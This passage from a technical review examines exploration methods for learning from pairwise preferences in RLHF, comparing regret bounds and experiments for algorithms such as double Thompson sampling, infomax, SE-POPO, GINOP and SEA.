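The experiments used a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, updated the gradients during training and retrained every 20 rounds, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. With five options and five features, and a true reward that was a squared or cosine function of the features, both neural algorithms had lower regret than the linear ones, whose regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

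### Why a wide range of rewards weakens the bounds

Most of these bounds hide a factor that depends on the range of the rewards. It is usually written

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\sigma'(\text{largest reward gap})},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic curve. For rewards between $-S$ and $S$, the largest gap is $2S$ and $\kappa$ is roughly $e^{2S}$. With $S = 1$ this is $e^2$, about 7. With $S = 5$ it is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Ben Yahmed and colleagues list $\kappa$ as a multiplier in the bounds for MaxInP, CoLSTIM and neural dueling bandits. The $e^B$ in the bound for FGTS.CDB has the same origin.

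This happens because near-certain preferences contain little information about rewards. If the gap between two responses is 8, the worse one wins about 3.4 duels in 10,000. If the gap is 10, it wins about 0.5 in 10,000. A learner would need thousands of duels to tell these cases apart, but only a few dozen to distinguish a gap of 0 from a gap of 2. The usual proofs convert errors in predicted preferences into errors in rewards, and they always use the worst conversion rate, which occurs where the curve relating reward gap to win probability is flattest.

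Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that this is a weakness of existing algorithms as well as of the proofs. They study training a language model on comparisons of its own responses. Several earlier methods compared a response from the current model with one from the original model. If the original model's response has reward 0, a response with reward 6 beats it 99.75% of the time, and one with reward 8 beats it 99.97% of the time. The current model wins nearly every duel in both cases, so it gets almost no guidance on how to improve further. If the two better responses were compared with each other, the one with reward 8 would win 88% of the time.

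### A stronger opponent at each stage

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent as the model improves:

1. Use the original language model as the opponent.
2. Train a new model on duels against it, with a bonus for a high predicted chance of winning rather than a high predicted reward.
3. Make the result the next opponent, and repeat about $R_{\max}$ times, where $R_{\max}$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards.

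Each stage needs to raise the reward by only a constant amount, and a lead of that size is easy to detect. Once the model's responses are at most 1.0 better in reward than the opponent's, the curve relating reward to win probability is steep enough to learn from. Chen and colleagues prove that a response's shortfall in reward is then at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in the probability of beating the opponent.

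On the order of $dR_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$ duels are then enough to find a model whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. This was the first such bound without a factor exponential in $R_{\max}$, but $R_{\max}^7$ is also large. For $R_{\max} = 10$ it is ten million, while $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller than one proportional to $e^{R_{\max}}$ only when $R_{\max}$ exceeds about 21. The main proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in the features, though an appendix relaxes this.

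The experiments used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained for three iterations with a simplified bonus because the full one was too slow to compute. Its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 40.1%, compared with 38.2% for XPO, which uses a reward-based bonus, and 36.1% for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without any bonus.

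### Comparing two responses that are both near the best

Two papers from 2026 keep the usual regret and move the exponential factor into a term that doesn't grow with $\sqrt{T}$. Both rely on the fact that duels become more informative as regret falls. If both responses are close to the best one, they are also close to each other, and the logistic curve is steepest where the gap is near zero. Both responses need low regret, because a poor opponent for a good first response would still make the outcome nearly certain.

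Ben Yahmed and colleagues call their algorithm GINOP. It compares the pair that maximises

$$\hat r(x,y) + \hat r(x,y') + \omega(y,y'),$$

where $\hat r$ is the best-fitting reward function and $\omega$ is the largest disagreement about the gap between any two reward functions that are consistent with the data. For linear rewards, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3$. The first term matches the lower bound. The second is negligible eventually, but "eventually" can be very far away: with ten features and $S = 5$ it is about 22 million, and the first term catches up only after nearly five trillion rounds.

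SI-CDB, from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, picks the highest-scoring response $a$ first. For the opponent, it searches over every other response $b$ and every plausible reward function $r$ for the highest value of

$$r_1(x,b) + 2\big[\text{lead of } a \text{ over } b \text{ under } r_1 - \text{lead of } a \text{ over } b \text{ under } r\big],$$

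where $r_1$ is the best-fitting reward function. A good opponent has a high estimated reward, and some plausible reward function must rate it much closer to $a$, or further above it, than $r_1$ does. With these coefficients, the combined regret of the two picks is at most the error of $r_1$ on the gap plus twice the error of the chosen $r$. No error about the unknown best response remains.

The proof then separates the rounds by the size of these errors. In rounds with small errors, both responses are near the best and the curve is steep. Rounds with large errors can add a lot of regret, but their number grows only logarithmically with $T$. For linear rewards between $-B$ and $B$, the leading term of the regret bound is $d\sqrt{BT}$, and the remaining term contains $\kappa^2$. The algorithm is computationally demanding because each round requires an exact search over all plausible reward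 functions. For practical use, Zhang and colleagues offer only approximations without guarantees.

Double TS should benefit from the same effect, because it also compares two candidates for the best response. Rules that pair a good response with a bad one should be hurt by it when the aim is to learn rewards. Neither proof covers Double TS, however, and the simulations are hard to use for ranking because each new algorithm won the tests its designers ran. GINOP had lower regret than MaxInP, CoLSTIM, FGTS.CDB and both neural algorithms in tests with 30 options and 2,000 rounds. Earlier, the paper that introduced CoLSTIM reported that it beat MaxInP, and the paper that introduced FGTS.CDB reported that it beat CoLSTIM.

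Some recent bounds still contain the exponential factor. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) studies an objective that penalises a language model for moving away from its starting point. Under this objective, regret grows only logarithmically with $T$, even without an exploration bonus, but the bound includes a factor of $e^{2\eta}$, where $\eta$ is a parameter of the objective.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also keep an exponential factor. Their method, DEPO, gives a larger bonus to pairs that differ in ways past duels have rarely covered. It measures coverage with the matrix $V$ from the linear model, and its features are the language model's internal representation, compressed to 512 numbers. Their theorem replaces $d\sqrt{T}$ with $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ when the duels are diverse, where $\gamma$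 is the least coverage that an average duel adds in any direction. Their assumptions seem to rule out any improvement from this change, although they present it as one. Each difference vector has length at most 1, so a duel's total coverage across all $d$ directions is at most 1. This means $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$, so the new expression is never smaller than $d\sqrt{T}$.

In the three-iteration set-up from the SE-POPO paper, DEPO scored slightly higher than SE-POPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 (41.6% against 40.1%), even though only DEPO's bound has the exponential factor. These bounds are therefore a poor guide to which method will work better on a language model.

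### What the theorems leave out

The theorems for contextual bandits take each pool of responses as given, so they don't account for any benefit from sampling a better pool. They also assume that the learner may compare a response with itself. If a system must instead show two different responses, and the runner-up is on average 0.2 worse than the best, regret over 10,000 rounds is at least 1,000, which equals $d\sqrt{T}$ for ten features.

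The guarantee for FGTS.CDB also assumes exact draws from the right distribution after every duel, which an ensemble of ten particles only crudely approximates. A response with a 1% chance of being the best usually won't score highest under any of the particles, in which case Double TS can select it only through the random fallback. If it scores highest under one particle, each draw selects it 10% of the time. The proof also doesn't cover the delay from updating in batches.

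Finally, the true reward function has to belong to the class that the learner searches. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, instead assume that the chosen class of functions contains the true preference probabilities. In the experiments of Verma and colleagues, the linear methods had a reasonable rule for choosing pairs and plenty of duels, but their average regret never shrank towards zero because no set of weights could express a squared reward. An embedding that leaves out something raters care about creates the same problem.

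## Experiments that train only a reward model

The regret bounds are little help in predicting which rule works best on real prompts, so the evidence for any rule comes mainly from experiments. The simplest experiments leave the language model unchanged and use the duels only to train a reward model, which then picks responses to new prompts. Dwaracherla and colleagues brought double TS to language models with an experiment of this kind.

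### Four rules and one simulated rater

The experiments compared double TS with passive exploration, Boltzmann exploration and infomax. The prompts were requests for help taken from a collection that Anthropic had published, and the learners ran their duels in rounds of 32. Infomax and double TS used the ensemble of ten particles, while Boltzmann exploration used a single network.

The simulated rater was itself a reward model, built on the much larger Gemini Pro and fitted to human choices in Anthropic's data. On new comparisons, its choice matched the human one about 75% of the time. During training, it picked the preferred response in each pair at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model.

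Each learner's score was its best-of-100 win rate on 2,048 new prompts, averaged over five random seeds. The win rate was computed by averaging the rater's preference probabilities; drawing a random verdict for each prompt instead would have added a standard error of about one percentage point. The same simulated rater answered the duels and scored the test, so the win rate measures how well a learner picked up this rater's preferences. It doesn't show whether the rules would rank in the same order if people made the choices.

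Double TS reached the highest win rate. With roughly 3,000 duels, it matched the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far short of double TS. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the rules that don't use uncertainty estimates. Among temperatures from 0 to 1,000, low ones worked best and very high ones did about as well as passive exploration. Comparing responses that already look good therefore helps even without uncertainty estimates, though not as much as double TS does.

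The comparison between infomax and double TS is the easiest to interpret, because both used the same kind of reward model. Double TS's lead over Boltzmann exploration is harder to interpret, since averaging ten networks can improve predictions even if the duels are no better. This effect was probably small, because the single network and the ensemble had similar marginal losses after training on 40,000 duels. But marginal loss measures accuracy on typical pairs, while best-of-100 depends on the few responses with the highest scores. Training both kinds of reward model on the duels that double TS collected would separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the choice of duels.

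### One prompt on which two learners disagreed

Dwaracherla and colleagues use the prompt with the 57.5% preference, where only double TS recovered from a wrong estimate, to explain how uncertainty helps. They write that double TS's estimates still included uncertainty about which response was better, which the algorithm then resolved, while Boltzmann exploration relied only on its mistaken estimate.

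The prompt came from the test set, so neither learner compared these two responses. Double TS must have recovered through duels on other prompts, which changed the scores of responses with similar features. Double TS sometimes selects a kind of response that only one particle ranks first, while Boltzmann exploration may hardly ever do so. A preference of 57.5% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.30. If a single network estimates this gap with the wrong sign, the first draw at a temperature of 0.1 picks the worse response about 20 times as often as the better one.

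Detecting differences this small requires learning across prompts. With only these two responses, it would take about 180 duels for a 57.5% win rate to be two standard errors away from an even split.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks because of how Dwaracherla and colleagues chose the two responses. One was the response double TS finally chose, and the other was Boltzmann exploration's. The two learners were therefore bound to end up on opposite sides of 50%, whichever one the simulated rater agreed with. On a prompt where the rater preferred Boltzmann exploration's choice, the same kind of graph would show double TS making the mistake. The average over 2,048 prompts is much better evidence that double TS is right more often. The example also leaves out infomax, so it can't show whether having uncertainty estimates is enough or whether it matters how the learner uses them.

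### Why infomax may have fallen behind

Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax fell behind because it selects responses to gain information, whether or not that information helps to find good responses. They did not test this explanation. If they are right, infomax should often compare poor responses, and its reward model should therefore be worse at identifying the best ones.

Data that Melikidze and colleagues later collected support the part about poor responses, since infomax compared worse responses than random pairing or double TS did. But training on infomax's comparisons raised the score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 0.297, compared with 0.278 for random pairs and 0.224 for double TS. Melikidze and colleagues regard differences of at least 0.02 as significant, so infomax clearly beat double TS and roughly tied with random pairs.

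This result shows that infomax's duels are not generally a waste. It doesn't refute the explanation, because a reward model can be more accurate across responses of all kinds and still be worse at choosing among the top few in a pool of 100. Both rules also differ from the versions in the 2024 experiment.

Two experiments that also trained the language model suggest the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues found that a pure-exploration rule led to a better final system than double TS did, although the responses it compared were the worst. Three of the four people who ran the 2024 experiment chose infomax for a new system they built with Asghari and colleagues in 2026. Their choice is only a hint, because they did not test infomax against double TS.

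The 2024 set-up may also have put infomax at a disadvantage because each learner kept only its most recent 3,200 duels for training. After 40,000 duels, it had discarded 92% of them, though the discarded duels still had some influence through the network's weights. Infomax moves on to other comparisons once it has resolved an uncertainty, so the duels that resolved it eventually drop out of the training data. Double TS keeps comparing likely winners, so its recent duels always resemble the choices it will face in the test. No duels were discarded in the first 100 rounds, so this could explain why infomax started well and had trouble later.

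Dwaracherla and colleagues also varied the amount of training, trying 1, 10 and 100 steps after each round. Infomax benefited from more steps, while the other learners began to overfit beyond some point. If infomax did best with 100 steps, the most they tried, it might have improved further with more.

One could test these explanations by keeping all the duels and measuring each reward model's accuracy separately on ordinary pairs and on pairs of excellent responses. If infomax collects the wrong information, its reward model should do well on ordinary pairs and badly on excellent ones. If discarding duels causes the gap, keeping them should close it. Dwaracherla and colleagues compare the rules only by win rate, and their results are consistent with either explanation.

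### The projection to billions of comparisons

Dwaracherla and colleagues also argue that double TS saves a larger percentage of duels as the amount of feedback grows. For each win rate, they plot the number of duels double TS needed on the horizontal axis and the number another rule needed on the vertical axis. They describe the curves as concave and take this as evidence for the trend, though they admit that the plots are not conclusive. They suggest that with billions of duels, efficient exploration might reduce the number needed by several orders of magnitude and bring "superhuman creativity" decades closer.

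With these axes, a concave curve that starts at zero would mean that the advantage of double TS stays the same or shrinks. For example, if passive exploration needs 30,000 duels where double TS needs 3,000, then it needs at most 60,000 where double TS needs 6,000, so the ratio stays at ten or falls. A growing advantage requires a curve that bends upwards, so "concave" may be a slip for "convex".

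A more serious problem is that all the win rates in the experiment appeared to level off. The ratio between two rules can then grow very large without either of them improving much. As an invented example, suppose that after $n$ thousand duels the win rates in per cent are

$$50 + \frac{20n}{n+10} \ \text{ for passive exploration}, \qquad 50 + \frac{25n}{n+5} \ \text{ for double TS}.$$

Passive exploration levels off at 70% and double TS at 75%. The numbers of duels needed are:

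| Win rate | Passive exploration | Double TS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10,000 | 3,300 | 3 |
| 68% | 90,000 | 12,900 | 7 |
| 69.5% | 390,000 | 17,700 | 22 |
| 70% | Never reached | 20,000 | – |

The ratio grows without bound as the win rate approaches 70%, but even after a billion duels, double TS would be only five percentage points ahead. A large ratio here mostly reflects how slowly passive exploration approaches its own limit.

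Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the reward model's limited capacity and expect a larger one to keep improving for longer. Yet in their tests of uncertainty estimates, widening the single network's layers from 128 units to as many as 2,048 brought no substantial improvement. The cause may instead be the frozen embedding or the small store of recent duels. The unchanged language model also limits how good the responses can get.

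The 2026 system provides a partial test of the projection, although it used infomax and trained the language model as well. With fewer than 20,000 duels, it matched a conventional method that had used 200,000. The larger figure that Asghari and colleagues give, a thousandfold saving with a million duels, comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of duels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. For any positive $b$, this curve eventually approaches a win rate of 100%, so the formula rules out any lower limit in advance. The projection also says how the conventional method would perform with a billion duels, 5,000 times as many as in the experiment. Tenfold savings are therefore a measured result in both experiments, but savings of a thousandfold or more are still a guess.

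### A Laplace approximation and a mixed choice of rival

An ensemble is not the only practical way to get plausible reward functions. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, train a single reward model and then estimate how far its weights could move without making the fit much worse. This is the Laplace approximation, which treats the weights as normally distributed around their fitted values $\hat\phi$:

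$$\phi \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\phi,\, H^{-1}\big).$$

The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves upwards as the weights move away from $\hat\phi$. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. A weight that the duels give little information about has low curvature and therefore a wide distribution.

For a large network, $H$ is too big to store. Cercola and colleagues apply the approximation only to the final layer, which has about 512 weights, so $H$ has about 262,000 entries. For all six million weights that they trained, $H$ would have 36 trillion entries. The method therefore ignores any uncertainty about the layers below.

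The learner draws a reward function from this distribution and takes the best response under it. It then gives every possible rival $y'$ the score

$$J(y') = \alpha\, S_{\text{strong}}(y') + (1-\alpha)\, S_{\text{uncertain}}(y').$$

$S_{\text{strong}}$ is high if the rival is likely to win duels, and $S_{\text{uncertain}}$ is high if the outcome against the chosen response is uncertain. The learner puts both scores on the same scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. With $\alpha = 0$, the learner follows the most-uncertain-rival rule. With $\alpha = 1$, it looks for a strong rival, as double TS does, but uses predicted wins instead of drawing another reward function.

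They tested the method with Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters, on prompts from Anthropic's data. PairRM, an existing reward model, acted as the rater, and the learner updated after every 200 duels. They measured how often the trained reward model predicted the preferred response on unseen prompts:

| Choice of pair | 1,400 duels, average of three runs | 3,500 duels, one run |
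|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| $\alpha = 0.8$ | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 59.3% | 63.5% |

Every setting beat random pairs, but none of these reward models is very accurate, since guessing would score 50%. Cercola and colleagues conclude that the best $\alpha$ moved from 0.5 to 1 as the number of duels grew, because exploration becomes less useful once the reward model is fairly accurate. The evidence for this shift is weak. With 1,400 duels, the scores for $\alpha = 0$, 0.5 and 1 are within half a percentage point of each other, while a test on 500 comparisons has a standard error of about two points. With 3,500 duels, $\alpha = 1$ beat random pairs by a large margin, 8.6 points, but in only one run. Random pairs scored lower with 3,500 duels than with 1,400, which also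 suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

A separate test without a language model gives stronger evidence for mixing the two criteria. The learner had to find the lowest point of the two-dimensional Rosenbrock function, a curved valley, by comparing points. In an analysis of 38 runs, it needed the fewest comparisons with $\alpha = 0.5$.

Cercola and colleagues did not compare their method with double TS or any ensemble, so their experiments do not show whether a Laplace approximation is better than ten particles. The result for $\alpha = 1$ suggests that duels between strong responses can train a reward model well.

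### Choosing which existing pairs to label

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study a different setting, in which each prompt already comes with two responses and the learner chooses which pairs to send to a rater. The learner aims to predict the preferred response in every pair, using as few of the rater's answers as possible.

Their main idea is that a large uncertainty may not matter. Suppose the estimated reward gap in one pair is 2.0, give or take 1.5, and in another it is 0.2, give or take 0.6. The first gap is much less certain, but its whole range, from 0.5 to 3.5, lies above zero, so the learner already knows which response is better. The range for the other pair runs from −0.4 to 0.8, so either response could be better. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

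$$D(z) - |\hat g(z)|,$$

where $\hat g(z)$ is the estimated reward gap for pair $z$ and $D(z)$ is the margin of error. The values here are −0.5 and 0.4, so the rule selects the pair with the small gap.

The greedy rule can need far fewer questions. Suppose there are $d$ pairs that each depend on a different feature, and the true gap is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number $\epsilon$. A rule that selects pairs only by margin of error spreads the questions almost evenly, so every pair gets as many as the hardest one needs, about $d/\epsilon^2$ in total. The greedy rule stops selecting the easy pairs early and needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 200 questions instead of 10,000.

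For a more elaborate algorithm, Zhao and Jun prove a guarantee on the number of answers needed to get every pair right with high probability, assuming a linear reward and no exact ties. The main term is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{g(z)^2}.$$

Here $z$ also stands for the difference between the two responses' features, $g(z)$ is the true reward gap, and $\lambda$ is the share of questions that goes to each pair. The numerator measures how uncertain the gap remains when the learner divides its questions according to $\lambda$. The pair with the largest ratio determines the result, and halving a pair's gap quadruples its ratio. Unlike the worst-case bounds of earlier work, the result is small when the given pairs are easy.

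They also prove that no reliable method can need much less when the true gaps are small. If no true gap exceeds $B$, the main term is at most $1/(8\sigma'(B))$ times a lower bound for all such methods, ignoring constants and logarithms. This factor is 0.6 for $B = 1$ and 19 for $B = 5$, but about 2,750 for $B = 10$, so the flat ends of the logistic curve weaken this result too. The algorithm also wastes effort by repeating all the questions from its main rounds at the end and fitting the final reward model to the new answers. It does this because its confidence intervals are valid only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of pairs.

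The experiments on real data used the greedy rule, which has no such general guarantee. Zhao and Jun took pairs from Anthropic's data, represented the responses with a frozen Gemma 2 model, and trained a linear reward model on batches of 50 answers. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted preferences on new pairs more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design, which selects pairs to reduce the overall uncertainty about the reward model's weights, started well but then stopped improving. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps, started slowly but nearly caught up.

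D-optimal design's path looks like infomax's in the 2024 experiment, and the two have a similar weakness, since both can use questions to reduce uncertainty that doesn't affect the final choice. But Zhao and Jun say D-optimal design stalls because it doesn't use the answers it receives. That explanation doesn't apply to infomax, which updates its particles after every batch.

The trained reward models also chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models scored the choices. On average, the greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at each of three budgets, but some of the confidence intervals included zero, and its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones.

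The elaborate algorithm was tested only on artificial data, in a simplified version. The proof does not cover this version because it reuses all its answers. On 100 pairs, 40 of them difficult, this version settled more than any alternative after about 10,000 answers and again after 20,000.

Double TS was not among the five alternatives, and with only two responses per prompt it would have had only one pair to choose. The two methods could be combined, with Double TS choosing the responses and the other method choosing the prompt, but their goals differ. A learner has to resolve near-ties to predict every pair correctly. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1, raters prefer the better one 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 duels between them before that lead over 50% equals two standard errors. A learner that only has to return a good response could skip those duels and lose at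 most 0.1 in reward by choosing the wrong one. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should do more than identify the best response, because a model that does so among three responses may still put the other two in the wrong order.

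## Experiments that also train the language model

Training the language model on the results of duels can add excellent responses to the pool, which choosing duels well can't do. If an excellent kind of response turns up once in 10,000 attempts, 0.2% of pools of 20 responses contain one. If training makes such responses ten times as likely, 2% of pools contain one, and if it makes them 100 times as likely, 18% do. The improvement can begin before any excellent response has been in a duel, because the model may learn from duels between ordinary responses to write in a style that excellent responses share.

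The duels then have to provide training data for both models, so a rule that works well with a fixed language model may do worse when the language model is also being trained.

### SEA

Liu and colleagues built SEA, short for "Sample-Efficient Alignment", to train both models together. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters that could already write summaries. Each post went through these steps:

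1. The current language model writes 20 summaries.
2. The learner draws one of 20 particles at random and takes the best summary under it.
3. The most-uncertain-rival rule supplies the other summary.
4. A simulated rater, a reward model with eight billion parameters, picks the summary to which it gives the higher score.
5. The learner updates the particles on random batches drawn from all past duels.
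6. The learner updates the language model on the new duel.

The learner handled 128 posts at a time, so a run of 50,000 duels updated the language model about 390 times. Most earlier experiments alternated between collecting duels and training only a few times. The particles take their embeddings from a separate frozen network with 0.4 billion parameters, so the features stay the same while the summaries improve.

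For the last step, Liu and colleagues tried three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. All three depend on how far training has shifted the language model towards the winner and away from the loser. If $\pi_0$ is the original language model and $\pi$ the current one, the shift is

$$u = \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)} .$$

At the start, $u$ is zero for every pair. If the current model is twice as likely as the original to write the winner and half as likely to write the loser, $u$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. The losses treat this number differently:

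| Loss | Formula | Effect on the language model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta u)$ | Always pushes $u$ up, but less and less strongly |
| IPO | $\big(u - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | Pulls $u$ towards a fixed target |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-\beta u)$ | Pushes $u$ up with constant strength until it reaches $1/\beta$, then stops |

The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the original. Liu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.2$ for SLiC, so the push stops at $u = 5$.

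The experiments compared SEA with an offline version, which learned from duels collected in advance, and a passive online version, which compared random summaries from the current model. Passive online training beat offline training at every model size and with every loss, and SEA beat both. With DPO, SEA needed a fifth to a half as many duels as passive online training to reach the same win rate. Its advantage was much smaller with IPO and SLiC, at least on the smallest model, so the benefit of choosing pairs depends partly on the loss used to train the language model.

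The same simulated rater picked the winner of each duel and judged the final summaries. All the experiments used one task, summarizing posts, in which a good answer is short and takes its content from the post. Liu and colleagues ran each experiment three times with different random seeds.

### Comparison with XPO and APL

SEA needs a separate ensemble, but a language model trained with DPO already acts as a kind of reward model. The DPO loss is the usual reward-model loss with $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ in place of the reward, so a response has a high implicit reward if training has made the model more likely to write it. Two methods earlier than SEA use this implicit reward.

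Active Preference Learning (APL), which Muldrew and colleagues introduced in 2024, chooses pairs of responses according to the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. It keeps the ordinary DPO loss.

XPO changes the loss instead of the rule for choosing pairs, adding a term that makes the implicit reward optimistic. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) explains optimism as acting as if the world were better than current estimates suggest, within the limits of statistical uncertainty. An optimistic learner tries an unfamiliar kind of response because it might be good, and stops trying it if it loses its duels.

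Neither XPO nor APL consistently improved on passive online training. XPO ended slightly above it with the 1-billion-parameter model but below it with the larger ones. APL learned much faster than passive training on the smallest model, but this advantage shrank as the models grew and nearly disappeared at 6.9 billion parameters. SEA beat both XPO and APL at all three sizes.

Liu and colleagues used the settings that the APL and XPO papers recommended. Those settings came from experiments with only a few rounds of training, so they may not have suited a system that updates after every 128 duels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) later added to the doubts about APL by finding that a rule inspired by it had no consistent advantage over random pairs.

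### Which parts of SEA matter

SEA combines several changes, so its lead over passive training doesn't come only from choosing pairs. One change is a second source of labels. For the first 1,000 duels, the language model learns only from the rater's labels. After that, the rater labels about 70% of the training pairs and randomly drawn particles label the other 30%, so the language model trains on about 43% more pairs than the rater judges.

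These extra labels also affect which responses appear in the pool. Suppose one particle in 20 favours summaries that open with a question. If the language model learned only from the rater, it might rarely write such a summary, and the learner would have little chance to test that particle's prediction. Training on the particle's labels as well makes these summaries a little more common, so some appear in pools and the rater can judge them.

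Liu and colleagues tested the parts with seven variants of the system, all using DPO and the smallest Pythia model:

| Variant | Choice of pairs | What learns | Answer to a test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | Language model | One response |
| 2 | Active | Both models | One response |
| 3 (SEA) | Active | Both, with extra labels from particles | One response |
| 4 | Random | Both models | Best-of-N |
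| 5 | Active | Both models | Best-of-N |
| 6 | Active | Both, with extra labels from particles | Best-of-N |
| 7 | Active | Reward model only | Best-of-N from the original language model |

Variant 1 is passive online training, and variant 7 keeps the language model fixed, following the design of Dwaracherla and colleagues. Among the variants that generate a single response, variant 3 did best, then 2, then 1. Among variants 4 to 6, which use best-of-N, variant 6 did best, then 5, then 4. Active choice of pairs and the extra labels therefore both helped in each group.

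Variant 7 stopped improving once its reward model had converged, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the limits of the fixed language model. Variant 5 also used active choice and best-of-N, and differed mainly in that its language model kept learning. This is direct evidence that the pool of responses had become the bottleneck, at least for a small model. A larger model might write good summaries often enough that choosing among them would keep helping for longer.

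Comparing variants 4 and 5 is the best way to measure the effect of actively choosing pairs, because both train the same two models. But the comparison doesn't show that the learner needs uncertainty estimates. Active choice also puts better summaries into the duels, since the first summary in each duel is always the best of 20 under some particle. None of the variants chooses pairs by predicted reward alone, as Boltzmann exploration does, so a single reward model might give some of the improvement.

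The effect of the extra labels is similarly hard to explain. They may help because they keep disputed responses in the pool or simply because they provide more training data. Labelling the same number of extra pairs with the ensemble's average prediction, rather than those of individual particles, would separate these effects.

### A different winner for each goal

Liu and colleagues also compared three rules for choosing pairs within the same system, again with the smallest model. They measured the quality of the summaries that each rule put into duels and, separately, how well the language model summarised new posts. The rules ranked as follows:

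| Rule | Quality of the summaries compared | Quality of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Double TS | 1st | 3rd |
| Thompson sampling with the most uncertain rival | 2nd | 1st |
| Pure exploration (largest variance in the reward gap) | 3rd | 2nd |

Double TS did best on the first measure, which matters when users read both responses. Its design would suggest this result, but it wasn't guaranteed once the language model could learn. A rule that trains the model faster gets better pools sooner, so it might eventually have shown better summaries than double TS even if it wasn't designed to. In this experiment, choosing two summaries from the top of the pool mattered more than training the model faster.

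A company paying for labels cares about the second measure. Both rules that select uncertain duels improved the trained model more efficiently than double TS did. Thompson sampling with an uncertain rival also did better than pure exploration, which suggests that including at least one probable winner in each duel helps.

Liu and colleagues offer two reasons for the weak result of double TS. Its duels are less informative, and because the two responses are similarly good, they produce smaller corrections to the language model. The second reason needs a qualification. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

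$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big].$$

Because $u$ starts at zero, the factor in front of the brackets starts at the same value for every pair, whatever the quality of the responses. The difference in the brackets is small when raising the probability of one response would change the weights in much the same way as raising the probability of the other. This is likely for two good summaries of the same post, which mention the same facts and share much of their wording. Two equally good poems could have hardly a phrase in common, so double TS might be at less of a disadvantage with poems.

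If anything, the rater in this experiment should have helped double TS, because it always preferred the summary with the higher score, even when the scores were almost equal. A rater who followed the Bradley–Terry model would choose each of two nearly equal summaries about half the time, and many of the resulting corrections would cancel out. Double TS selects more of these close pairs than the other rules do, so noisy answers would probably hurt it more.

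### Why the result differs from the 2024 experiment

With a fixed language model, double TS had beaten infomax by a wide margin. Training the language model is an obvious explanation for the reversal, but Liu and colleagues changed several other things too:

- **The score.** Dwaracherla and colleagues tested best-of-100, which depends on the reward model's accuracy at the top of the pool. Liu and colleagues tested the language model's own writing.
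- **Past duels.** The 2024 learners discarded all but the latest 3,200. SEA draws on every duel it has collected.
- **The rule.** Infomax measures the variance of the preference probability, but the pure-exploration rule in SEA measures the variance of the reward gap.
- **The rater.** The 2024 simulator made random choices according to the Bradley–Terry model.

The second difference is consistent with the suspicion that discarding duels held infomax back in 2024, but it can't confirm this because no experiment has changed only whether duels are discarded. Testing all three rules with the design of variant 7 would be more informative, because the language model would be fixed and the learner would still keep every duel. If double TS came out ahead there, training the language model would probably explain the reversal. If pure exploration won again, the reversal would have to have another cause.

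### A language model as the rater

For a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues replaced the reward model with GPT-4o-mini, which compared the two summaries and chose one. They reran SEA, passive online training, APL and XPO with the smallest Pythia model.

SEA still learned fastest and finished highest. The results varied more than before, possibly because the judge's answers were less consistent. APL learned quickly at first, but passive online training later overtook it. With the original rater, APL had a clear advantage at this model size. XPO was unstable early on but ended above passive training. The rankings of APL and XPO therefore depend on both the rater and the model size, while SEA did best in every setting that Liu and colleagues tried.

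The comparison of the three selection rules was not repeated with GPT-4o-mini, so the evidence that double TS trains a worse language model than pure exploration comes from one model size, one task and a rater without noise.

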